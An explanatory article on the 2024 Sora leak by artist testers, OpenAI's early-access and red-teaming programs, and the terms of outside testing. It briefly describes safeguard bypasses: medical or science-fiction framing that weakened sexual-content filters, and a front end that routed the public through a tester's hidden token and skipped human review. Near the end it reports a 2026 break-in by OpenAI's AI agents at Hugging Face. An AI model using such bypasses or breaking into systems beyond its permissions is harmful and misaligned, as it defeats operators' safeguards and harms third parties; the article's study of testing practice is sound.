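# The November 2024 Sora leak: the artist testers' protest against OpenAI and its lessons for outside testing

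## What happened: Sora's early-access program and the leak of 26 November 2024

Sora was a text-to-video model made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It generated short videos from typed descriptions of scenes. OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024, released it to paying customers on 9 December that year and discontinued it in 2026. Between the preview and the release, people outside the company could use it only by invitation.

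On 26 November 2024, a group of invited artists calling themselves "Sora PR Puppets" opened Sora to anyone with a web browser. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of relying on unpaid testers and of art-washing, or using artists and their work to improve the image of a company or product. Their page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then paused access for all the artists in the program and said participation was voluntary. The Washington Post, quoted in Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024), called the protest "unusual", because companies tightly control what early testers say and harsh criticism seldom becomes public.

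Nine months of waiting had made people curious about the model. The February clips looked realistic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took prompts from the public on X and posted the results, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how typical the clips were. Later reports suggested a less finished product. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, citing The Information, reported that the February model took more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. The filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get one he could use, because characters and objects kept changing from shot to shot.

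### The two groups of outside testers

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the fullest account of who used Sora before its release. A system card is a developer's description of a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. This one describes two groups of outsiders with different roles.

One group did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the weaknesses. These testers worked from nine countries, from September into December 2024, and went through more than 15,000 generations. (Testing in early 2024 had used a Sora model without the safeguards meant for the finished product.) The red teamers tried to get sexual, violent, illegal or deceptive material out of the model, and sometimes succeeded. For instance, prompts with a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI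 added more. They would also feed their most worrying clip back into Sora and develop it into material that no single prompt would have produced.

The artists belonged to Sora's early-access program, also called the alpha, which was unpaid but gave them free use of the model before its release. OpenAI wanted to learn from them what would make Sora useful for creative work. By its count, more than 300 users in over 60 countries sent more than 500,000 requests in nine months, well over a thousand each on average. Their feedback changed parts of the product. For example, after artists explained how a visible watermark limited what they could do with a clip, OpenAI decided to let paying customers download videos without one.

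The protesters, however, wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", which combines the two jobs. Even with OpenAI's division into groups, one person could still have done both, and some of the artists may well have understood their invitation that way.

### The morning of the leak

The artists put up a page under the account name PR-Puppets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and small demonstration programs. The page had two tabs, one for the letter and one with a box where visitors could type a prompt.

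Word spread on X. TechCrunch tried the page and met a long queue, but several users had already uploaded clips, most with OpenAI's visible watermark. BGR's *OpenAI’s AI-powered video maker Sora appears to have leaked* (2024), time-stamped 11:57 a.m. Eastern, credited the news to an X account named @legit_rumors. TechCrunch found that the tool no longer worked by 12:01 p.m. The artists then put a notice at the top of the page saying, "After 3 hours, OpenAI shut down Sora's early access temporarily for all artists." If their count is right, the page had opened by about nine that morning.

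The artist Jake Elwes, one of the organizers, later wrote in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) that users had generated 217 videos before the shutdown. No outsider has confirmed the number, but the page's software kept a log of finished clips, so the organizers could have counted them. That is very few compared with the half a million requests that the artists had sent through the program by December. The leak drew attention because of who had done it and because the public had waited so long to try the model.

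The group gave no names at first but began to list members over the day. The final letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, has 16 named entries, followed by "other anonymous Sora testers". Elwes credited an "anonymous hacktivist" with helping to bring the letter about, but did not name the page's programmer or the tester or testers whose access the page used.

### How the front end worked

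The artists built a front end, the web page a user sees, which passes requests to a model running elsewhere. Its code survives in a copy that another Hugging Face user, tsoe (2024), uploaded on 14 December under the title *sora*. The copy warrants some caution because it comes from a third party and dates from after the shutdown, but it matches what observers reported on the day of the leak, including the names of individual settings.

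In the copy of the program that Hugging Face hosts, a visitor typed a prompt and chose a length of five or ten seconds and a resolution between 360p and 1080p. The program sent these choices to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model running on the company's computers. The request included an authentication token, a secret string that identifies the authorized user making a request. Here the token was login data of the kind a browser sends to a website, and the request went to the address of Sora's own site. A visitor's request therefore appeared to OpenAI's computers to come from a tester.

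OpenAI's servers returned a task number. The program checked every five seconds whether the task was done, and stopped after sixty tries. When a clip was ready, the program downloaded it, showed it to the visitor, and saved it with its prompt to a collection used for a public gallery on the same page.

OpenAI's automatic filters stayed in place during the leak because they ran on the company's side. The front end's code includes a message for videos that OpenAI blocked. The artists had complained that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before a tester could share it. The front end bypassed this human review by publishing each clip in its gallery as soon as it was finished.

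The copy may also explain the long queue, because it allows only one generation at a time. If that setting was in place all morning, 217 videos in three hours works out to one about every fifty seconds, which is plausible for a fast version of the model serving one visitor at a time.

Users who read the code thought they had found a faster version of Sora. The AI developer Tibor Blaho, whose analysis appears in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), noticed that the requests specified a variant named "turbo" and a style named "natural", which implied that Sora had several versions and a choice of preset styles. Blaho was right about the variant. Thirteen days after the leak, OpenAI released Sora Turbo, which it described as significantly faster than the model it had previewed in February.

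The leak did not give anyone Sora's weights, the numbers learned in training that would let them run the model without OpenAI. The file list of the original page, *PR-Puppet-Sora* by PR-Puppets, shows three files totaling less than 18 kilobytes, while the weights of a large video model take up gigabytes. The artists did not publish the token either. It was in the page's hidden settings, where visitors could use it but not read it.

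This is why OpenAI could end the leak within a morning. It only had to stop honoring the shared token, whereas it could not have recalled leaked weights. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, made the same comparison in Fortune and judged the loss of access "much less devastating" than a leak of the full model. The copy that tsoe uploaded shows the difference, since it produced only an error message without the hidden settings. The clips were harder to recall. The gallery disappeared from the page, but anonymous users had archived dozens of videos with their prompts and, as Quartz reported, shared them on X and Reddit.

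### The press coverage

The Verge's *Artists say they leaked OpenAI’s Sora video model in protest* (2024) credited TechCrunch with the first report, although the X account that BGR cited must have posted before BGR's story and may have posted before TechCrunch's. Both The Verge and TechCrunch hedged at the start, writing that the artists "claimed" to have leaked Sora or "appeared" to have done so. They had reason to, because OpenAI would not confirm on the record to The Verge that the leak was real. By the time Goldman's article came out at 5 p.m., an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fortune that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this", which came close to confirming the leak.

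Many outlets presented the leak as a revolt. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator* has a typical headline, but the article explains that the signers did not oppose AI as an artistic tool and that many had adopted it early. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI's Sora temporarily shut down after protests from artists* was just as sympathetic and made the same qualification. Articles that drew on the Washington Post, including Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* and heise's *Criticism of OpenAI*, also gave the view of another tester, the musician André Allen Anjos, that the protesters did not speak for most artists in the program.

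Several mistakes got into circulation, and some of them change the meaning of the event:

- **What leaked.** Goldman described the API as "special code", and the headline of *Hundreds of Unpaid Artists Rebel* by Yadav (2024) had Sora's "secrets" leaking. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* reported that the artists had shared their access keys. They had shared the use of a key, which stayed hidden. The same article put their anger down to a slow rollout, while the letter is about the terms of the program.
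- **When.** TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* placed the leak late on Tuesday and the shutdown on Wednesday morning. Both had happened by noon on Tuesday. Quartz wrote that OpenAI had "halted the rollout" of Sora, when what it had paused was the testers' access.
- **How many.** Yadav's headline turned the few hundred members of the program into hundreds of rebels. Gizmodo counted 16 authors of the letter, Latin Times counted 19 signers, and the Washington Post's figure, repeated in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hits pause on video model Sora after artists leak access*, was about 20. These lower counts are compatible. The list grew during the day, one of its entries names a studio and two people, and some testers stayed anonymous. The more than 630 signatures that Quartz reported on Wednesday morning are another matter, because anyone could sign the letter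 in support.

Only MSPoweruser's *OpenAI's Sora model got "leaked"* reported that OpenAI had muted users of its Discord server, a chat forum, who mentioned the front end. The article includes no screenshot or named witness, and TechCrunch, The Verge, Fortune and The Decoder did not report the muting. The claim could be true, since moderators of a company forum might well remove links to a leak, but it is unconfirmed.

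### The pause, the release and the end of Sora

The pause affected everyone in the early-access program, including the large majority who had no part in the protest. It is unclear how long it lasted. OpenAI called it temporary but did not say when access would return, either in its statements to reporters that day or in its launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024). According to a footnote in that announcement, a "small group of early testers" could already use a restricted feature for putting real people's likenesses into videos, so some early testers had access by 9 December. OpenAI did not specify whether they were artists from the alpha, or whether the rest of the 300 regained access before the public release.

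There is no sign that the protesters faced legal action. OpenAI had a possible ground for complaint, because it told TechCrunch that testers had agreed to use Sora "responsibly" and to keep details confidential. Writing thirteen days after the leak, Elwes mentioned only one consequence for the artists, which was that they had chosen to "burn their tokens", giving up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI initiative. OpenAI did not announce a ban, though it is hard to imagine the company inviting them again.

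OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, the date of Elwes's account. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans could now make clips of up to 20 seconds, twice the limit on the protest page, at the same maximum resolution of 1080p. The release excluded anyone under 18 and, at first, users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Heavy demand led OpenAI to stop creating new Sora accounts for a while, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). The company also continued to present the model through artists, publishing launch-day profiles such as *Minne Atairu & Sora* (2024), about an interdisciplinary artist who used the tool.

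The timing of Sora's release can be explained without the leak. In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that Sora would be available by the end of the year, and the turbo model was already running when the artists opened it to the public. The protest may have moved the release a few days earlier or later, but no public evidence shows that it did.

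OpenAI released a second version, Sora 2, in September 2025, together with an app for sharing the clips. On 24 March 2026, sixteen months after the leak, it announced that it would discontinue both the app and the API. The reasons reporters found were commercial. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, wrote that Sora had used a great deal of computing power without the revenue to justify it, while OpenAI was trying hard to cut its losses. An OpenAI spokesperson also cited growing demand for compute. The app closed on 26 April 2026 and the API on 24 September.

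## Judging the artists' charges against the record

OpenAI responded to the artists' charges with a short statement to reporters, which Gizmodo printed in full. It said the artists in the alpha had "shaped Sora's development, helping prioritize new features and safeguards". It also said that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that OpenAI would keep supporting artists through grants, events and other programs. The statement does not address several of the charges, so most of the evidence has to come from the system card, other testers and what the protesters wrote later.

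### What the letter claimed

Elwes and colleagues complained about the terms of the early-access program and OpenAI's reasons for running it. They wrote that hundreds of artists were giving a company worth $150 billion unpaid labor through bug testing, feedback and experimental work. A few would win a screening of their films in a competition, which the artists called minimal compensation. OpenAI's staff had to approve every output before a tester could share it. The artists concluded that the company was luring them into art-washing, to make the world think Sora was useful to artists.

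The letter is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The artists said OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had opposed AI as an artistic tool. They recommended four open-source video generators (CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow), which artists can run and modify themselves, and encouraged artists to train models on their own data. They asked for "fair compensation" without naming a sum. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a contract or of training Sora on artists' work without permission.

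The copyright complaint came later, when Elwes opened the December account of the protest by asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off-limits to artists if theirs is not off-limits to OpenAI. In the letter, testers complained about a program they had joined, but Elwes's argument would justify a leak by anyone whose work a company had taken, however well the company treated its testers.

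### Unpaid labor

OpenAI replied that the artists did not have to send feedback or even use the tool. If so, the company did not force anyone to work, but volunteers can still do useful work without pay. OpenAI did not claim to have paid the artists for testing, and in the same statement it credited hundreds of artists with shaping the product.

The system card helps explain how both halves of the statement can be true. OpenAI wrote that, besides the change to watermarks, it learned from the artists' use of Sora to allow more latitude on some sensitive subjects than it would in ChatGPT. It also used prompts from the alpha, attacks devised by red teamers and text generated by GPT-4 to build its tests of how Sora handled nudity, violence, self-harm and deceptive election content. It based its lists of blocked terms partly on results from early users. Artists could contribute to this work just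 by typing prompts, without filing a bug report. A program without duties could therefore still supply OpenAI with a good deal of research material, which is roughly what the artists meant by "unpaid R&D".

The artists' charge that OpenAI was treating them as "training data" has weaker support. On the published evidence, OpenAI used their prompts as test data. It names AI trainers, red teamers and employees as the sources of human feedback in Sora's training data, and does not name the alpha artists. It does say that the artists' requests "informed enhancements in model behavior", so it may have made some indirect use of them.

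It is harder to say whether the artists got a bad bargain. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), one alpha artist called the conditions "more than fair". Testers had free access, no duty to report bugs or promote the company, and a head start on other professionals. The artist gave Sora's price after release as $200 a month, the cost of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Nine months of access at that rate would have cost $1,800. However, OpenAI also included Sora in its cheaper Plus plan, and some testers probably joined late. Free access was decent payment in kind for an artist who wanted to use the tool anyway, but poor payment for one who spent weeks documenting its faults.

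Tim Boucher, who commented on the letter on his own website, found nothing unusual in the arrangement, since software companies routinely rely on unpaid labor from their users. He is right, but this shows only that the practice is common. Boucher, too, wanted companies to find ways to pay artists who help build these tools. The protesters compared OpenAI's valuation with the artists' lack of pay, but a valuation is a poor measure of what one tester's help is worth. A better comparison is with what companies pay other outsiders for similar work.

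### Prizes, screenings and other rewards

The artists mentioned their "free and unlimited access" to Sora as well as the competition, which The Decoder reported as the only benefit on offer. Some testers received more than that. The writer in Domus entered OpenAI's internal contest, where the prizes were around $1,500, and described exhibiting alongside other artists and traveling at the company's expense. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI provided access, and in some cases funding, for a program of Sora shorts at the Tribeca film festival and for gallery exhibitions. The art news site Artnet pointed to Alexander Reben, OpenAI's first resident artist.

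Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily did especially well. In their talk at a company event, recorded in OpenAI's *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025), Selviz recalled that they were among the first ten artists OpenAI invited. They showed their 90-second film *Protopica* at the Vancouver International Film Festival in October 2024. About three months after the leak, OpenAI screened it at Sora Selects, a public event at a New York cinema. It then gave both artists three-month fellowships in its Forum, the community that hosted their talk. Sora Selects may well have been the competition the protesters had in mind, though their letter doesn't name it.

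The rewards went beyond screenings, but the money and exposure went to a minority. An artist who won no contest may have received nothing beyond the use of Sora. The artists had reason to complain that hundreds contributed while OpenAI chose only a few to reward.

### The promise of red teaming

The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised them a role as red teamers, but OpenAI describes red teaming in the system card as a separate and much smaller operation. The red teamers made about 15,000 generations, roughly 3 percent of the number of requests the artists made. OpenAI thanked 20 red teamers and the company ScaleAI by name, but thanked the artists only as a group. None of the letter's named signers is among those 20, though some people signed under pseudonyms, so an overlap is possible.

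The two roles were closer in practice than this division suggests. OpenAI thanked both artists and red teamers for testing early models and informing its risk assessments, and it used prompts from both groups in its safety tests. Elwes later described the program as an alpha testing "red teaming" initiative (quotation marks in the original).

Neither side has published the invitation, so it is unclear exactly what OpenAI promised. If OpenAI offered the artists red teaming, they have a fair complaint, because it then gave that job, and the credit by name, to other people. Their complaint is much weaker if "red teaming" was their own summary of a looser offer.

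### Approval before sharing

The approval rule is the most specific charge in the letter. OpenAI did not mention approval in the statement that Gizmodo printed or in the comments that Goldman, Artnet, The Decoder and Tom's Guide reported.

Some of OpenAI's other remarks come close to denying that there was an approval rule. It told The Decoder that the artists' only duties were responsible use and confidentiality. Tom's Guide gave confidentiality as the sole obligation, and Artnet reported that the program had no explicit usage requirements. If those accounts are complete, there was no approval rule. However, DIYPhotography's *Angry artists leak OpenAI’s video generator Sora* and Data Phoenix's *OpenAI's Sora may have been leaked by a group of early testers* both pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what counted as responsible use or a confidential detail. Any clip from an unreleased model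 reveals something about it, such as how long its videos run or how well it keeps a face steady. OpenAI could have treated every clip as confidential until its staff cleared it and described this to reporters simply as confidentiality, in which case it and the artists were describing the same rule.

The testers' accounts conflict. The writer in Domus remembered being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights, which contradicts the letter. The terms may have changed over nine months or differed between groups of artists. One artist may also have seen a quick check for copyrighted material as a formality, while another saw it as censorship. Selviz said *Protopica* came out through OpenAI's official social media accounts. This is consistent with a controlled release process, but it doesn't show that the two artists couldn't have posted the film themselves.

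Artnet asked the protesters whether OpenAI had legal standing to stop them from sharing what they made, and they declined to answer. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a tester to reveal specified information, might explain their silence, though they had already taken a bigger risk by opening Sora to the public than they would have by quoting a clause. If OpenAI's silence were the only evidence, I would call the charge plausible. But one tester contradicted it and there is no contract to consult, so it remains unproven as a rule for the whole program.

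### Art-washing

The word "art-washing" is modeled on "whitewashing" and "greenwashing". Campaigners have applied it to oil companies that sponsor museums, such as BP, which long supported the Tate galleries in Britain, and to property developers who bring galleries into poor neighborhoods before rents go up. When a company with something discreditable to cover up funds art or hosts artists, the public begins to associate it with the artists' independence and good taste, and artists who might have criticized it have a reason to keep quiet. The charge therefore holds only if the company has something discreditable to cover up, as well as using art in its marketing.

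The protesters were vague about what that was. They said OpenAI wanted to "tell the world that Sora is a useful tool for artists", which on its own describes advertising. But the dispute over training data was an obvious candidate. Goldman noted that artists had objected for several years to the use of their work in generative AI. Engadget recalled that Murati said in March 2024 she wasn't sure whether Sora had been trained on YouTube videos, and that YouTube's chief executive warned a month later that such training would break the site's rules. Friendly artists are valuable to a company in that position because they suggest that the people with the most to lose have accepted the product.

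OpenAI did use artists to promote Sora. Less than six weeks after the preview, it published *Sora: first impressions* (2024), a post about its work with artists and filmmakers. The director Paul Trillo praised Sora for "bringing to life new and impossible ideas", and the film collective shy kids liked its surreal results. OpenAI admitted in the post that it had "many improvements to make". Still, if a company publishes favorable remarks while confidentiality discourages unfavorable ones, the public gets a skewed sample even when every remark is sincere. Confidentiality did not keep every problem from the public, since the press reported that Patrick Cederberg, a member of shy kids, had trouble getting usable clips.

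There is also evidence that the program was more than publicity. If OpenAI had wanted only a few testimonials, it would not have needed some 300 artists or had any use for their prompts in its safety tests. The writer in Domus had no duty to promote the company and would have turned down the invitation if there had been one. OpenAI added in the system card that taking part in testing was "not an endorsement" of its policies or deployment plans, but it published this after the protest, and few people who saw the promotional clips would have read it.

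The two main charges are in tension, because the more real development work the artists did, the less plausible it is that OpenAI ran the program mainly for publicity. OpenAI's reply that artists had shaped Sora defended the program as genuine, but also confirmed that the company had benefited from unpaid help. The program most likely served both development and publicity. Boucher took the publicity for granted and wondered why anyone who disliked it would have signed up. The protesters' answer is that OpenAI "lured" them with the promise of a partnership. It is well established that OpenAI promoted Sora through artists, but not that it deceived them about this, again partly because the invitation is missing.

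### Whom the protesters spoke for

The press put the number of protesters at about 20, which would be some 7 percent of the program if all of them belonged to it. Data Phoenix reported only that the group included "at least two members". Elwes attributed the protest to "artists and activists" and thanked two co-editors of the letter, Joe Parslow and Hugo Crick-Furman, who are not among the named signers. The letter's list of names ends with "other anonymous Sora testers", which implies that the people named were testers too but doesn't prove it for each of them.

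The protesters could be right about the program's terms despite being a small group, since one honest tester can accurately report a rule. Their numbers matter more for claims about what hundreds of artists suffered. André Allen Anjos, the tester who denied that the protesters spoke for most artists in the program, said most were "excited about being involved", according to Tech.co. He also said his NDA limited what he could tell reporters. There is no sign that anyone polled the other 280 or so artists, and their silence is weak evidence for either side, because the same kind of agreement would have restrained an unhappy tester who wanted to keep access.

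The fullest dissent is an article in Domus, published three days after Sora's release. Its writer agreed with many points in the letter but disliked its portrayal of the alpha artists as naive pawns, and noted that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months before pulling out a few weeks ahead of the launch. The writer also acknowledged having an interest, since association with a leading AI company was good publicity for a lesser-known artist. Selviz and Sainsily were warmer still, but they expressed their gratitude as OpenAI fellows at the company's own event, so it is weak evidence about the program's terms.

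Ryan Morrison, who wrote the Tom's Guide article, objected to the timing. He thinks testers with early access should save their criticism of the platform until it goes live and other people can try it. That is sensible advice for complaints about the quality of Sora's videos, but less so for complaints about the early-access program, because by the release the artists would have had no leverage left to change its terms.

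The group did little to persuade doubters after the first day. One of its artists was at first open to questions from Artnet, but the collective then decided not to answer and referred the reporter to the letter. Artnet had wanted to know whether the artists feared repercussions, and whether a public release of Sora would end their concerns about gatekeeping. The second question was soon no longer hypothetical, because OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers within two weeks.

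### Open tools as a remedy

Some of the protesters' supporters cared more about openness than about pay. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Goldman that the leak was "deeply ironic" because OpenAI had begun as a company whose research was open to all. He thought the artists' action was something to celebrate by the standard of that original mission. His criticism would apply even if OpenAI had paid all the testers well.

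Constant Dullaart, an artist and professor in Nuremberg, conceded in *Refusing to build another highstreet* that the artists had not released the model. He valued the leak as a symbol, because the protesters had given up a privilege to make a point. His practical argument was that a video model reproduces the biases in its training data, and that artists can work on those biases directly with open-source tools, while a closed product limits such changes to keep the product easy to use. This is a stronger reason for preferring open tools than any in the letter.

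Another essay in the same online collection, *Visible Resistance*, is credited to Jianwei Xun, whom the collection presents as a philosopher. In 2025, the Italian writer and publisher Andrea Colamedici acknowledged that he had invented Xun and had used AI in writing a book under that name. The essay's praise for the artists is therefore not the support of an independent scholar. The essay still correctly observes that every share and news story about a protest against free publicity also drew attention to the product.

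The writer in Domus also wanted generative AI to be open source, but could not afford to follow the protesters' advice to use open tools. Professional work with those tools takes powerful hardware and technical skill, as the protesters had acknowledged in their letter. For an artist without either, a month or two of Sora for $200 to $400 was the most practical way to make a video. The writer asked instead for lower prices, and for scholarships and discounts for students and poorer professionals.

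## Setting terms for outside testers: role, pay, freedom to speak and access

Several of the artists' charges would be easy to settle if the public could read their invitation and contract. Anyone who runs a similar program can avoid that kind of dispute by putting five things in writing before the first tester logs in: what the testers are there to do, what the company will pay them, what they must keep secret, how they get and lose access, and where they can complain.

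OpenAI's other arrangements with outsiders are a useful comparison. OpenAI (2023) recruited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety for its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool it could call on to test models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with third-party assessors, outside organizations that evaluate a model's capabilities or safeguards. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) gives advice on designing and reporting such evaluations.

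| Program or document | Role | Pay | Confidentiality and publication | Withdrawal of access | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early access to Sora for artists, 2024 | Product feedback; prompts also used in safety tests | No wage; free access, prizes for a few | Confidentiality; approval of clips disputed | Terms undisclosed; OpenAI paused everyone after the leak | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Finding harms | Paid per project; rate undisclosed | NDA, sometimes indefinite | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
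| OpenAI's terms for assessors, 2025 | Checking safety claims | Money or API credits offered to all; rates undisclosed | NDA; written approval before publication | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI's playbook, 2026 | Designing and reporting evaluations | Not covered | Says what to report, not who approves it | Not covered | Not covered |

The playbook leaves many of these terms unspecified because it is about measurement. Evaluators who follow it would state what claim they are testing, which tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for cheating or deliberate underperformance, but they could still be unpaid and unable to publish.

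No source shows that the Sora protest caused any of the later terms. OpenAI was promising to pay red teamers a year before the leak, and neither the 2025 terms nor the playbook mentions the artists. The program closest in time to the protest is described in OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which invited safety researchers to try the company's next models and closed to applicants on 10 January 2025. The invitation does not mention the protest, or pay and confidentiality, which the artists had just been arguing about.

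### What the testers are there for

A tester can look for harms, suggest improvements to the product or help promote it. The Sora artists ended up doing some of each, since OpenAI used their prompts, feedback and films.

Mixing the jobs lets the company recruit once and learn how people behave when they are trying to make something they care about. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary users turn up outputs the designers never anticipated, even without deliberately attacking the system.

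A red teamer needs more support than that. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper OpenAI staff published five days before the leak, describes instructions that might cover the model's known limits, its existing safeguards and the risks to test first. Testers then record their findings, usually in a set format, with the prompt, the output, the type of harm and a severity rating. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many variations, and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. A stray prompt from an artist can also be a seed, but somebody else then has to work out what went wrong and how much it matters.

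Testers also need to know what they are agreeing to, because a filmmaker who accepts an invitation to try a creative tool has not volunteered for red teaming. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teamers who must think like a harasser or a sex trafficker and then study what the model produces. They expect red teamers to suffer some of the same psychological injuries as content moderators, though they acknowledge that there is little research on red teamers. Warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic may help.

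Promotion is the easiest job to separate from testing. A company can commission a film or testimonial, pay for it and label it as paid. The praise will seem less spontaneous, but testers who only wanted to improve the product will no longer have to wonder whether they are being used to advertise it.

OpenAI had external members of its Red Teaming Network test Sora's successor, Sora 2. The overview of the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions only internal red teamers, but a later section describes the external testing. The testers tried to get past the model's safeguards on sexual content, extremism, political persuasion and the use of people's likenesses, and OpenAI adjusted its filters and blocklists in response. It did not disclose how many outsiders took part, how long they worked or what they earned, so it is hard to judge how thorough the testing was.

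An organizer can easily check for confusion by asking a few testers and a few employees, separately, to describe the testers' job in one sentence. If the testers say "red teamer" and the staff say "early user", the program has the same confusion about roles that appeared in the artists' letter.

### What to pay for

If OpenAI had paid 300 testers $50 an hour for 20 hours each, the bill would have been $300,000, or $1,000 per tester. The hours and the rate are assumptions, since OpenAI has published neither, but even 100 hours each would have cost only $1.5 million, which a company of OpenAI's size can afford. Paying people in more than 60 countries would have added contracts and paperwork, but cost alone is a weak reason for paying nothing.

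Deciding which hours to count is harder. An artist who spends a weekend making a film with Sora is testing the product, but is also producing work the artist may exhibit or sell. OpenAI's other programs avoid this problem because OpenAI commissions the work. It pays members of its Red Teaming Network for time on particular projects, which might come to as little as five hours a year. In OpenAI's own white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list "fair compensation" among the protections red teamers should have, alongside informed consent and mental health resources. If OpenAI promised the artists a red-teaming role, the paper supports their claim to be paid for it.

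Unpaid expert testing is still common. According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies often reward outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights". More than 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models at the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023. Unpaid testing can work well for a single event, but the researchers doubt that it scales. A long unpaid program will also tend to lose people who can't afford to work for free.

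Paying testers also has a serious drawback, since it can compromise their independence. OpenAI says that no payment to an assessor depends on the results and that some assessors decline money. This rules out buying a favorable finding outright, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that assessors have steadier funding that does not come from a single developer. Such a fund makes sense for safety assessments that governments and customers rely on, but it would be excessive for 300 artists trying out a video tool.

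For artists, the independence problem is mostly that viewers will rightly discount a paid artist's praise for Sora. Free access is also valuable in itself, as the alpha artist who wrote for Domus argued. Ahmad and colleagues treat early access as a possible source of unfairness, because it gives testers with business or research interests a head start. An artist who sells AI-generated films would have this advantage.

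The best compromise is probably to give free access, with no duties attached, to anyone who wants to explore, and to pay for any work the company assigns, such as writing a structured bug report, trying a list of prompts or appearing at a screening. If 30 of the 300 artists each did 20 hours of such work at $50 an hour, the cost would fall to $30,000.

Companies can also pay outside testers through bounties. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, OpenAI lists rewards of $200 to $20,000 for finding security flaws. A bounty pays only for discoveries, so the company spends nothing on idle testers, but someone who searches carefully for a week and finds nothing earns nothing. A security bounty would also leave much of what the artists contributed unpaid, since a watermark that spoils a shot is not a security flaw.

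### What testers may say, and who approves it

A company has good reasons for some secrecy before a release. Competitors would like to study an unfinished model, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that publicizing a new way around the safeguards can help people misuse the model. These reasons don't justify secrecy about how the company treats testers. Gillespie and colleagues note that NDAs have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions. A fair agreement would therefore state that testers can discuss the program's terms, including pay and approval rules, with anyone.

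In 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors. They make the terms of the agreement and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. Assessors may publish noncommercial research only if OpenAI first approves it in writing. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports that three assessors have published under this process. One extract ends most confidentiality after two years and exempts results from the publicly released version of a model. None of the extracts sets a deadline for OpenAI's answer or provides an appeal.

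There is no evidence that the artists' agreement resembled the assessors' contracts, which became public a year later and cover a different kind of work. If it did, OpenAI could have held back any clip made before the release, and the artists could not have quoted the clause that allowed this.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked under a narrower veto for its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, so they could not soften its conclusions. That gives readers more reason to trust the report.

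A program for artists could use the same principle. The company would list what it needs to protect, such as unannounced features, and review clips only for those things. It would have, say, five working days to answer, after which the artist could publish. This takes staff time, and a clip will occasionally embarrass the company. In a program without such limits, the warning signs are unanswered requests and public comments from testers that all seem positive.

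The question of who may say what remains unsettled at OpenAI. In October 2026, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

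The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it says the three mishandled, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

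Korbak, Wang and Balesni were employees, and employees normally owe a company more discretion than unpaid artists do. Their case still matters for outside testing because evaluators depend on what staff tell them. If employees can't tell which conversations are safe, they will say less, and the evaluation will suffer. A company that invites an evaluator should write down what its staff may share and name someone who can quickly clear anything else. Written rules also protect the company, since it can point to the one an employee broke.

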